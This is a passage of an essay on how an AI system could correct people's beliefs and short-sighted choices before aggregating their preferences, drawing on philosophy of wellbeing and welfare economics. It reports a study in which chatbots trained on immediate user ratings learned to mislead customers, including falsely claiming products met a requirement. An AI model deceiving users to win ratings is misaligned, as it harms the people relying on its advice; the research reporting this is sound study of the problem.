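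Loeb (1995) traces full-information theories to the intuition that a person's good must be connected with what moves or could move her, and the intuition that her motivations improve when she has the facts.

Richard Brandt made this into a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly confronts her desires with the relevant facts, represented "in an ideally vivid way" and at an appropriate time. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a post in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy.

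Brandt's test goes further than correcting Ana's beliefs, because it can remove a basic desire. Brandt wanted to count a desire as irrational only if repeated exposure to the facts would actually weaken it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* doubts that he can limit how many desires the test removes in this way, because what "would actually" happen under an imaginary treatment still depends on what one can conceive of happening. A very persuasive AI system might be able to weaken almost any desire by repeating well-chosen facts. Keeping basic desires fixed rules this out, and whether they should ever change is a question about reflection.

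Another difficulty is that a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times. Her fully informed counterpart already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up. Similarly, a labourer who never learned mathematics gains little from the fact that he would enjoy proving theorems if he had.

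To solve this, Peter Railton treated the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors in reasoning about means. The adviser would tell the filmgoer to look up the times. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" theories.

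Railton leaves open what standard the adviser should use. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an adviser who has learned to love expensive wine but knows that his actual self has a less refined palate. We might tell him to recommend only what his actual self would enjoy enough to justify the price, or simply to be benevolent. But benevolence means wanting a person's wellbeing, which the theory was supposed to define. This circularity is a serious problem for a definition, but less serious for the calculation about Ana, where her own values of 10 and 2 are the standard and the system needs no adviser.

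One might also ask why a theory that bases a person's good on her desires should correct those desires. The philosopher David Enoch compares this with repairing a watch, which we do because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows. By analogy, correcting a person's desires suggests that something is good for her independently of what she desires. Sobel answers that with more information she knows what each option would really be like, so her preference is about the option itself and not a misdescription of it. This seems a good reason to correct Ana's belief about X, whether or not informed preferences constitute her good.

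### One mind and many possible lives

Sobel's defence is notable because he had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that full-information theories are unworkable. To say which of several lives is best for a person, her informed self must know what each would be like. Sobel thinks that she could know this about some lives only by living them, and that living one may make her unable to experience another without bias. Rosati, as Shemmer summarises her, similarly objects that the informed self would have to hold conflicting points of view at the same time.

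We could imagine that she lives the lives in turn, forgets each one afterwards, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive her mad. Murphy (1999) quotes a deeper reason for doubt from Sobel, which is that the limitations that full information removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do. For example, someone who remembered a thousand other lives might be unable to appreciate lifelong devotion to one village.

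Yudkowsky answers that the system should use the person's current values to judge a description of these experiences, rather than give the experiences to the informed self. He notes that if he were addicted to heroin he would think heroin an excellent idea, and he doesn't want a system to treat this as a reason to give it to him. He concedes that this shifts part of the difficulty to working out how current values apply to unfamiliar experiences. His answer also helps less with the pineapple, because tasting it would change the person's current indifference.

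A more modest reply is that most decisions require far less than full information. Ana needs to know one probability, and she can learn it without living another life. Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that a theory of what is good for people must give the right answer in every case, while a method for estimating it can be useful without being perfect. These replies work well for X and Y, but less well if an AI system proposes to transform people's whole way of life, because they may have no experience that would help them judge the result.

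Sobel also objects that an adviser used to a far better existence might think the actual person would be better off dead, as some of us might think of ourselves after severe brain damage. Yudkowsky suspects that the adviser would reach this judgment because it measures the actual life as a loss from its own position. He would give it an accurate model of the actual person's reactions so that it could see ordinary improvements as large gains. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating several informed versions of a person and letting them vote and bargain. This deals with disagreement between her informed selves at different ages, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 think the "better off dead" objection still counts against their proposal.

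### Presentation and authority

Velleman objects that facts affect people differently depending on how they learn them. A patient may react differently to "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die". A photograph of one casualty may affect her more than either number. All three can be accurate, and we can't tell from Brandt's phrase "ideally vivid" which to use. If the patient accepts surgery after one presentation and refuses it after another, she has no single informed preference, and whoever picks the presentation determines whether she accepts.

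One remedy is to vary the presentation. Sobel says that a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would involve cleansing the palate between samples and changing the order of the flavours. An AI system could likewise present the same evidence in several fair ways, and count a preference as informed only if it stays the same. If it changes, the system should report that the preference is unsettled. Calculating Ana's preference from her probabilities avoids some of this problem, because the system doesn't need to observe her reaction to the evidence. But somebody had to ask her how much she values success, and the wording of that question could have affected her answer.

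Rosati also questions whether the informed self has any authority over the actual person, who may reply that this better-informed being is not really her. Murphy compares this objection to the doubt about whether the decisions of imaginary contractors in social contract theories bind real people. The comparison matters for a Pareto rule meant to give everyone a veto, because even if Ana would have agreed to Y if she had known the risk, that does not mean she has agreed.

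Rosati is unsure how strong the objection is. She allows that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the actual person to seek a better view. By that test, a version of Ana who has learned one probability can probably speak for her, since Ana wants to know whether the thing works. It is much less clear that a version who remembers a thousand lives could.

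Shemmer describes a case where a person's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts allow but do not require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer would rule out this advice unless it could be justified to the actual person, at least in principle. If that person could not follow the reasoning, it should make sense to someone well-informed whom she has good reason to trust. A developer could apply this requirement to an AI system without settling what makes something good for a person.

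### Estimating informed opinion in groups

Political scientists have tried to estimate what people would think if they knew more. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public and give participants balanced briefing material. The participants discuss the issue in moderated small groups, question experts with opposing views, and answer the same survey again. Organisers may also survey a control group that took no part, to see whether opinion changed for other reasons.

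Participants in a deliberative poll hear moral arguments as well as facts, so those who change their minds may not have been correcting a false belief. The published averages, like pooled ratings, can also hide individual objections. If support for a plan rises from 60 to 70 participants out of 100, 25 may have come to support it while 15 turned against it, and those 15 would now veto it.

Researchers can also estimate "enlightened" opinion from an ordinary survey. They ask factual questions and policy questions, then fit a statistical model that predicts people's opinions from their knowledge, age, income and other characteristics. They use the model to predict what opinion would be if everyone had answered all the factual questions correctly. For example, suppose each additional correct answer is associated with a rise of three percentage points in support for a policy. If a group has 60%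 support and averages five correct answers out of ten, its estimated informed support would be 75%.

This method costs less than bringing people together, but it assumes that ignorant people who learned the facts would think like knowledgeable people of similar background. Those who follow politics closely may have different values to begin with, and the model's estimate of the effect of knowledge would then include that difference in values. A government might use either method to estimate where public opinion would move, but an AI system can't use them to determine whether Ana in particular would still object.

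### Ratings with the benefit of hindsight

A method from AI training comes closer to correcting individuals' beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *RLHS* that a user who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to predict how its advice will turn out. The chatbot can influence that prediction, so training on such ratings rewards it for making users too optimistic. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, another AI model simulates what the user does next and what results. An evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the advice.

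The researchers tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Most of the training used a language model in place of human customers and judges. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' choices fell. One chatbot falsely told a customer who needed a screen with 8K resolution that two of the products had it. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

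Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for an online experiment with ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, questioned one of the two chatbots, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service on a five-point scale. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
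|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

"Real value" was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. If they bought a suitable product, it was the lowest available price for a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

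The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is good evidence that ratings can depend on false beliefs, because the same people rated the same service and only what they knew had changed. But this was an easy case, because the researchers had assigned the requirement. Nobody had to work out what the customer wanted, and a product either met the requirement or did not.

The design also reveals harmful purchases better than missed opportunities. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer who had wrongly rejected a suitable product never found out. This kind of hindsight could show Ana that she was wrong to accept X, but not that she was wrong to refuse Y. A fuller simulation would also have to show her what happens if Y goes ahead.

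Even then, one simulated outcome isn't enough to determine Ana's informed preference. She gains 8 and will rate X highly if it works, but loses 2 if it fails. Her preference depends on the average, 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1. Counting how many simulated Anas are satisfied isn't enough either. If Y had a 30% chance of harm, seven out of ten simulated Anas would be pleased with it, even though it would leave her worse off by 1 on average.

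Human evaluators may already make some allowance for luck. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they also consider what could have happened, and may prefer a decision that turned out badly if it would have gone well in most plausible circumstances. Their ratings would then be more sensible than ratings based only on outcomes, but harder to interpret, because a developer would not know which alternatives an evaluator had in mind.

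In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation, then asks again after a related real event, such as the arrival of a booking confirmation after a request for travel advice. In a two-week trial, the extension recorded 182 conversations from eight participants, 71 of which had follow-up ratings. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and when trust changed, it usually fell. Participants attributed the changes to checking the advice against other sources and reconsidering their options, not just to the passage of time.

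With only eight participants, a few individuals could have produced this pattern. The extension also can't show whether the chatbot's advice caused the later event, and the researchers don't claim that the later rating is the correct one. Still, real events have an advantage over simulated ones because the AI system's mistakes can't determine what the user sees.

*From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes showing people simulated consequences before they decide, and illustrates the idea with scenarios. Ana could look at several possible futures for X and still make the final decision herself. This would respect her veto better than a silent correction. But if developers reward the system for getting her consent, it has an incentive to show her attractive futures, which is the problem Liang and colleagues tried to remove.

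### How the correction goes wrong

Often there is no agreed fact to put in place of a person's belief. If experts put the chance that X works at anywhere between 5% and 15%, Ana loses on every estimate and the disagreement doesn't matter. If their estimates run from 10% to 40%, X is bad for her according to some and good according to others. A system that simply picks one figure would be deciding the case itself. It would be more honest to report that her informed preference is unknown, and under a rule that forbids making anyone worse off, this should normally mean leaving things as they are. (People who agree on a change only because their beliefs conflict raise a separate problem.)

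The system may also be confidently wrong. Suppose that the real chance of harm from Y is 40%, but the system confidently estimates it at 5%. Ana's own estimate of 50% was much closer. The system would report that Y is worth +1.5 to her, when it is really worth 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2. Simulated hindsight would not reveal the error if the simulation used the same 5% estimate, because nearly all the simulated Anas would come to no harm. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give a chatbot no incentive to mislead its users, since they do not depend on what the chatbot says. Even if that is right, the chatbot could still misinform users by mistake.

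An AI system's error in correcting beliefs is more dangerous than one person's mistake because it affects everyone at once. When a thousand people judge a risk for themselves, some will overestimate it and block the change. If the system replaces all their estimates with its own and underestimates the risk, it can remove every objection.

A third danger, perhaps the hardest to detect, is that the system mistakes a value for an error. Ana refuses Y, which has a benefit of 2, because she puts the chance of harm at 50% and the loss at 10. Y is therefore worth 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 to her. But it would also be worth −3 if she put the chance at 5% and the loss at 100, since 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3. In that case she has the facts right and refuses because she dreads the harm. A system that has only her refusal to go on cannot tell these cases apart. If it assumes that she has misjudged the risk when she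 hasn't, it will "correct" a belief she doesn't hold and conclude that she would welcome the change.

The same thing can happen when a system is confident about what people enjoy. Arbital gives the example of a vegetarian who would like the taste of pepperoni best. Giving him pepperoni pizza doesn't help him, because he has made no factual mistake about its flavour. Greaves and Lederman assume that full information and rationality do not include any claim about what is objectively better for the person, such as that the grass-counter is wasting his life. If the system's result depends on a claim like that, the system is applying a theory of what is good for the person rather than estimating the person's informed preference.

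### What a checker should ask to see

Anyone who reviews such a system, whether a regulator, an auditor or a representative of the people affected, should ask for a record of each person's preferences before and after the correction. The record should list every belief the system changed, with the evidence for the new belief and the evidence that the person held the old one. It should also show what the system took the person's basic desires to be and how it measured them. In Ana's case, the record would show that the system changed the probabilities but not the values of 10 and 2. If the system changed any of the values, the reviewer should not accept the result as an informed preference.

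The checker should then ask how far the probabilities could move before the verdict changed. For both X and Y, it changes at 20%. The system's past forecasts can show whether we can trust its estimates within that margin. If it gave a 5% chance of harm in 20 similar cases, we would expect about one to have ended in harm. Four harmful outcomes would be evidence that the true risk is nearer 20%, at which point Ana gains nothing from Y. Twenty cases are too few to be conclusive, so the checker should require stronger evidence of other kinds for a system with a short record.

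Finally, the checker should compare the system's predictions with what happens when real people learn the facts. If the system predicts that 90 out of 100 people who object to a change would drop their objections if they knew the facts, someone can explain the evidence to a random sample of the objectors, in more than one way, and ask whether they still object. The results would show how reliable the predictions are, but the people who weren't asked would still not have consented. Anyone who understands the evidence and still refuses should count as refusing.

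## When people agree only because their beliefs conflict

The evidence showed which of Ana's beliefs was wrong, so an AI system could correct it. Sometimes people's beliefs contradict one another, so at least one person must be mistaken, but nobody knows who. If they all favour a change only because of that disagreement, the change passes a Pareto test on expressed preferences even though they cannot all be right to expect a gain.

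The standard example is a duel between two men who can either fight or stay at home. Each values winning at +1, losing (and dying) at −5 and staying at home at 0, and each believes he will win with probability 0.9. Each therefore expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 from fighting, so the duel passes even the strict form of the test.

Now suppose both men held the same belief. If p is the probability that the first man wins, he expects p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, and the second man expects (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p. These add up to −4 whatever p is, so at least one man must expect a net loss. This holds even if the two men's units aren't equal, because the first man expects to gain only if p is above 5/6 and the second only if p is below 1/6, and p can't be both.

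Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel with these payoffs to argue that society has no compelling reason to adopt a preference merely because everyone shares it. Both men prefer to duel only because they want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs about who will win. The economists argue that this agreement cannot justify the duel, but they do not claim that the duel should be forbidden.

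### Agreement without shared reasons

Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He argues that an observer who endorses a group's choice needs a reason for it, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer therefore has to consider why each person prefers the option. If their reasons contradict one another, the observer can't accept them all, and the Pareto principle provides no way to choose between them. The observer can still favour the option, but only by accepting one side's reasons as correct. Mongin assumes that the people are rational and reflective, so the problem does not depend on anyone being foolish.

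Mongin's example is a poor country with old crafts and a peaceful way of life, which could get a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to disappear, and expect goods and people from across the river to end it. The others treasure it, and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation will build it as soon as they agree. Mongin thinks the organisation should give their agreement no weight, because one group or the other has misjudged what the bridge will do.

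Mongin extends the argument to cases with no uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group values the end of the old way of life at +3 and the comfort of the poor at −1, because it fears that the poor will become politically demanding. The other group values them at −1 and +3. Each citizen gains 2 overall, but Mongin still considers the agreement spurious because their reasons conflict.

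This extension seems much weaker for a test of whether anyone is worse off. Nobody has made a mistake about the bridge, and nobody will be disappointed by it. People with different tastes often gain from the same change, as when someone who prefers apples trades with someone who prefers bananas. An AI system that refused to help them because their reasons differed would block most ordinary trade. (One might still object to the first group's dislike of the poor becoming more assertive, but that is an objection to the content of a preference.)

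When the conflict is about facts, an obvious remedy is to count unanimity only if people's beliefs agree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require society to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree on how likely each option's outcomes are. Earlier theorems showed that, if people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a society that maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous preference must in effect let one member dictate its beliefs or its values. Under the restricted condition, society can combine everyone's probabilities into one belief and everyone's utilities into one scale. With equal weights, each man's combined probability of winning the duel is 0.5, which gives him an expected utility of −2.

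Even shared beliefs can mislead, as Mongin shows with an urn in which one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Before the draw, the chance of an even total was 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But someone who has drawn a white ball will put that chance at 0.1, since the total is even only if the other person drew white too. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two. Both people would therefore have refused a bet on an even total, even though it was sure to win.

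*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the restricted condition, which can commit society to a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. A planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool that information, and so does an AI system that has interviewed everyone separately. In the urn case, the system could tell each person what the other said and ask again, and both would change their answers.

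### One belief under which everyone gains

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) adds a second condition to the ordinary test. Everyone affected must still prefer the change given their own beliefs, but there must also be at least one belief that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared that belief. In symbols, some probability distribution q must satisfy Σ q(s) × u_i(x, s) > Σ q(s) × u_i(b, s) for every affected person i, where the sums run over the possible states of the world s. The duel fails the second condition because q would have to give the first man both a more than 5/6 chance of winning and a less than 1/6 chance.

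The economists compare a trade in fruit with a bet on oil. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, Bob values a banana as much as two apples, and each starts with one of both. They trade so that she has two apples and he has two bananas. Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if oil costs more than $100 and Bill will get both if it doesn't. The equations for the two trades are identical, and everyone's expected utility rises from 1 to 4/3. But tastes can't be mistaken, whereas Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, so the fruit trade passes the no-betting test and the oil bet fails it.

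The condition allows some deals between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose the initial $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 0.3 but offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. He would expect to gain at any probability above 1/6, and Agnes, who risks nothing, would expect to gain at any probability above zero. The deal meets the condition because their disagreement is not the reason for it.

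A regulator can apply the condition without finding out what anyone believes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler imagine a pension fund and an investment bank that must justify a trade by presenting a single belief under which neither loses. Similarly, an auditor could ask an AI system to present a single belief under which no one loses before it carries out a change that everyone has accepted.

The system could exploit this if it also chose which possibilities to consider. Suppose it adds a third outcome to the duel, in which both men miss, make friends and gain 10 each. Both men think this is impossible, but if they were certain of it, they would both expect to gain, so the duel now passes. The economists recognise this difficulty and say that the possible states need to be chosen carefully. They are reluctant to exclude beliefs that nobody holds, because when people disagree, at least one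 of them is wrong and all of them may be.

Another limit of the no-betting test is that it can't detect a plain mistake, as Ana's case shows. Everyone accepted change X, and all four people gain under Ana's belief that it has a 0.9 chance of working. X therefore passes the test, although the evidence puts the chance at 0.1. Because the test detects only agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs, it has to be used in addition to correcting people's beliefs. A stricter alternative, which the economists credit to Gayer, would require each person to gain under every person's beliefs. If the system's evidence-based estimate counted as one of those beliefs, X would fail and the investment in Agnes's company could still pass.

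### Every reasonable belief

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet about a pillow. Joe thinks the chance that it contains natural down is 0.9, and Bob thinks it is 0.1. They agree that the loser will pay the winner $100. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner will replace it for $50. Each expects to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. But whatever is inside, the $100 only passes from one to the other, so together they lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

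Their criterion evaluates an option under every reasonable belief, which normally means every weighted average of the beliefs people hold. An option is "belief-neutral inefficient" if, under each of these beliefs, some feasible alternative would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. The alternative can vary with the belief. If Joe is right about the odds, the bet is worth $35 to him and −$85 to Bob, so both would do better if Bob paid Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. If Bob is right, both would do better with a payment from Joe to Bob instead of the bet.

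In the duel, the reasonable values of p run from 0.1 to 0.9. Between 1/6 and 5/6, both men would do better at home. At 0.9, the first man expects +0.4 from fighting and the second −4.4, so staying at home benefits both only if the second man compensates the first. If he can, and the first can do the same when the odds are reversed, the duel is inefficient under every reasonable belief. If neither can pay the other, the duel is efficient at 0.9. But staying at home is still efficient under every reasonable belief, because fighting always leaves at least one man worse off in expectation. Brunnermeier and colleagues would have a planner choose an option that is efficient under every reasonable belief when there is one.

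Suppose Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would bring a $100 benefit with no need for a replacement. The bet then loses $35 in total under Joe's belief but gains $85 under Bob's, so there is no verdict. Brunnermeier and colleagues would leave the market alone in such cases.

They describe their approach as a form of "collective paternalism" because it disregards people's own expectations. They restrict it to cases where the planner is sure that distorted beliefs explain the choice. If Joe and Bob are betting for fun, the entertainment may be worth the loss of a pillow.

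If the men are at home and ask an AI system to arrange the duel, the no-betting condition gives it grounds to refuse. But if they have already agreed to fight and the system proposes to stop them, the baseline is the duel, and each man expects to lose 0.4 from the intervention. Stopping the fight therefore fails the ordinary Pareto test on their own beliefs, and it also fails no-betting Pareto, which includes that test. Under the belief-neutral criterion, the system could stop them despite their objections. A developer who wants everyone to have a veto would have to accept the duel in this case or add a separate rule against helping people kill each other.

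### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that the fact that everyone expects to gain from an option can be a poor guide to choosing it, even when everyone agrees on the odds. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. The other would give one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leave the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. The second medicine has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825 for each child, so it is better for both by the usual test.

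Teresa, who gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, would choose the first medicine if she knew who would be left at 0.65, whether that was Bill or Adam. She therefore knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now, without that information. In the duel, one man will die and the other will gain 1. An observer who thinks the death matters more than the gain would keep the men at home whichever of them was going to die, and so should favour keeping them at home now.

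The principle does not apply when the right choice depends on the missing information. Barry should invest if Agnes's company will succeed, but not if it will fail. The criteria therefore treat the duel and the investment as follows.

| Criterion | The duel | Barry's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto test on people's own beliefs | Passes | Passes |
| No-betting Pareto | Fails | Passes |
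| Belief-neutral efficiency | Favours staying at home | Favours investing |
| Full information | Favours staying at home | No verdict |

Unlike the Pareto test, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument requires Teresa to compare one person's loss with another's gain. The second medicine has the higher total (1.65 against 1.6), so a utilitarian would choose it whichever child was going to do badly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow that an equal chance of perfect sight might make the unequal outcome less unfair, which could be enough to justify the gamble.

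They consider what Teresa should do if Adam and Bill were adults who asked for the gamble. They doubt that respect for autonomy would require her to agree, because the adults' preference would still rest on ignorance and because the medicine is hers to give. But if she were their agent, and each had instructed her to pursue his expected interest, she might well have good reason to do what both wanted. An AI assistant that two people have hired looks more like an agent, while one that allocates public resources also has other duties. This makes it harder to defend a single rule for every AI system.

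### How an AI system comes to bet for its principals

An AI system can end up making bets between the people it serves, its principals, without anyone proposing one. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell study such systems in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) contains an earlier version of the result, which gives two conditions the system must meet for its policy to be Pareto optimal by its principals' own beliefs. It must judge each principal's prospects by that principal's beliefs, and over time give more priority to the principals whose beliefs better predicted what it observes.

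The reasoning takes only a few steps. Suppose the system serves two people with starting weights w_1 and w_2. A policy that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs maximises

w_1 × E_1[U_1] + w_2 × E_2[U_2]

for some choice of weights, where E_i[U_i] is person i's expected utility by her own beliefs. Now consider what the system should do if it makes some observation o. Person i cares about that part of the plan only to the extent that she expects o to happen, so it enters her expected utility multiplied by P_i(o), the probability she gave it. After observing o, the system should therefore maximise

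w_1 × P_1(o) × E_1[U_1 | o] + w_2 × P_2(o) × E_2[U_2 | o].

Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights are

w_i′ = w_i × P_i(o) / (w_1 × P_1(o) + w_2 × P_2(o)).

If the weights start equal, and the first person gave o a probability of 0.9 while the second gave it 0.1, the new weights are in the ratio 0.45 to 0.05, or 9 to 1. A second observation to which they gave the same two probabilities would make the ratio 81 to 1. The formula has the form of Bayes's rule for updating confidence in two hypotheses, but here it determines how much each person's welfare counts.

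For example, Eva and Finn own a farm that will produce 100 tonnes of grain whether the spring is dry or wet, and they let an AI system divide the harvest. Eva puts the chance of a dry spring at 0.9 and Finn puts it at 0.1. As in Drexler's model, each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount they receive, so the system maximises the weighted sum by dividing the grain in proportion to the weights. After a dry spring, Eva gets 90 tonnes and Finn gets 10. After a wet one, the shares are reversed.

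Eva and Finn each expect to gain 0.9 × ln(90/50) + 0.1 × ln(10/50) = 0.37 compared with a fixed equal split. But under any shared probability of a dry spring, their expected gains add up to ln 1.8 + ln 0.2 = −1.02. The arrangement has the same structure as the duel and fails the no-betting test for the same reason. Eva and Finn never asked to bet on the weather, but a system that always split the harvest equally would not be Pareto optimal by their own beliefs.

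### Whether the system should honour such bets

The best argument for honouring the bet is that people may refuse to share an AI system on any other terms. Eva and Finn each value the bet, given their own beliefs, as highly as 72 tonnes for certain. Suppose that without it they would go to court over the farm, and that each is confident enough of winning to value the lawsuit at 60 tonnes. Neither would accept an equal split of 50, but both would accept the bet. Whoever turns out to be wrong about the weather still gets 10 tonnes, which may be more than the loser of a lawsuit would keep. The bet then replaces a lawsuit, which is also a gamble and a more destructive one. The same could be true of governments or companies that would otherwise compete for control of a powerful AI system, each expecting to win.

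Respect for people's judgement also supports allowing the bet. Someone who defends expressed preferences on Sugden's grounds could say that Finn is entitled to bet his own grain.

The objection is that under any shared forecast at least one of them expects to lose, even if nobody can yet say which. The losses can also become extreme. After two dry springs, with Eva and Finn each making the same predictions as before, Finn would receive 1/82 of the harvest, or about 1.2 tonnes. He may by then agree that he misjudged the climate, but this would not restore his share, because his weight depends on the probabilities he gave before seeing the evidence. Forecasting badly seems a poor reason for someone's welfare to count for almost nothing. If Eva knew much more about the weather than Finn, she could also use the arrangement to take his grain with his full consent.

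The system could instead learn from the evidence without changing how much each owner's interests count. If it follows Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in averaging the two owners' beliefs, and then applies Bayes's rule, a dry spring shifts the weights on their forecasts to 9 to 1 in Eva's favour. It would then rely mostly on Eva's forecasts when deciding what to plant, but still divide the harvest equally. The drawback is that both owners, given their own beliefs, would prefer the shifting shares.

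An equal average of people's beliefs is only one possible shared belief, and one confident but badly mistaken person could pull it far from the evidence. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) examines which belief a planner should use when people's beliefs conflict and the planner worries that they are distorted. The analysis is theoretical, so a developer would still have to establish how far to trust each person's beliefs in a real dispute.

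The case for shared beliefs and fixed weights seems stronger if a Pareto rule is meant to keep people from harm. If the rule is meant to stop the system from doing anything people would refuse, a bet like Eva and Finn's can be acceptable, but the system should first tell each of them what the other believes and why, and then ask again. Some disagreements would then disappear, as in the urn case, and so would the reason to bet. People who still wanted to bet would at least know that the other side expected them to lose.

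This defence works only when the people who make the forecast also bear the loss. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler find the case for restricting bets most compelling for institutions that manage other people's money. An AI system serving two governments would be in a similar position. If it gave less weight to the government that had predicted badly, millions of citizens would bear the loss, many of whom may never have agreed with the prediction.

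## Correcting for short-sighted choices

Ben has no false beliefs for an AI system to correct, but he accepts X and refuses Y because he gives later effects half the weight of immediate ones. Economists call this present bias if he would not apply the half weight when planning ahead.

The usual formula, which the economist David Laibson made popular in the 1990s, has two discount factors. If u_t is the benefit a person receives at time t, she values her prospects at that time as

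U_t = u_t + β × (δ × u_{t+1} + δ² × u_{t+2} + …).

The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary impatience and shrinks a benefit further with each period of delay. The factor β (beta) multiplies all later effects equally, whether they come tomorrow or in ten years. Someone with β = 1 has no present bias. Ben has β = 0.5 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, δ = 1.

On the day, X is worth +0.5 to Ben and Y is worth −0.5. With β at 1, X is worth 3 − 5 = −2 and Y is worth −2 + 3 = +1, so both signs reverse.

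Ben would reverse these choices himself if asked in advance. Both effects of each change would then be in the future, so β would multiply all of them. X would be worth 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1 and Y would be worth 0.5 × (−2 + 3) = +0.5. This reversal separates present bias from ordinary impatience. If Ben had β = 1 and δ = 0.5, he would make the same choices on the day, but one period earlier X would be worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = +0.25, so he would still accept it. He would care less about later effects, but consistently, and a system that "corrected" him would impose its own view of how much the future matters.

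The system therefore needs evidence of what Ben would say in advance. His choice on the day isn't enough because, like Ana's refusal of Y, it could come from an error or from a value. He would also accept X if he had no bias and the later loss were 2.5 instead of 5.

If the system corrects both Ana's beliefs and Ben's present bias, the results are as follows.

| Person | Change X | Change Y |
|---|---|---|
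| Ana, with the best-supported probabilities | −1 | +1.5 |
| Ben, with β = 1 | −2 | +1 |
| Carl | +0.5 | −1 |
| Dana | +1 | +6 |
| Pareto test | Fails | Fails |

X now has two losers. Only Carl still stands in the way of Y.

### Why the planner might outrank the chooser

Setting β at 1 favors the preferences Ben has when he plans over the ones he has when he chooses. He is the same man with the same information both times, so this needs a justification.

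One reason is that someone who needs only a person's consent in the moment can leave that person much worse off over time. Suppose a lender offers Ben 1 unit today in return for 1.5 tomorrow. Ben gives tomorrow half the weight of today, so he values the offer at 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.25 and accepts. If he accepts it every day for a month, he receives 30 units and pays back 45. An AI system that needed only Ben's consent on the day could keep making him poorer without overruling him.

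Many people also give priority to their own planners, for example by asking a friend to hide the cigarettes or by putting savings where they can't easily reach them. If Ben does this, the system is following his own ranking of his selves when it gives the planner priority.

But people sometimes know more when they choose than when they planned. A woman may plan to give birth without an epidural and then ask for one during labour. Few people would want a hospital to enforce her plan, because she now knows how much it hurts. A man who planned to go running may wake up with a sore knee. Both reverse their choice as the discomfort gets close, just as people do with present bias, but they now have information they lacked when they planned.

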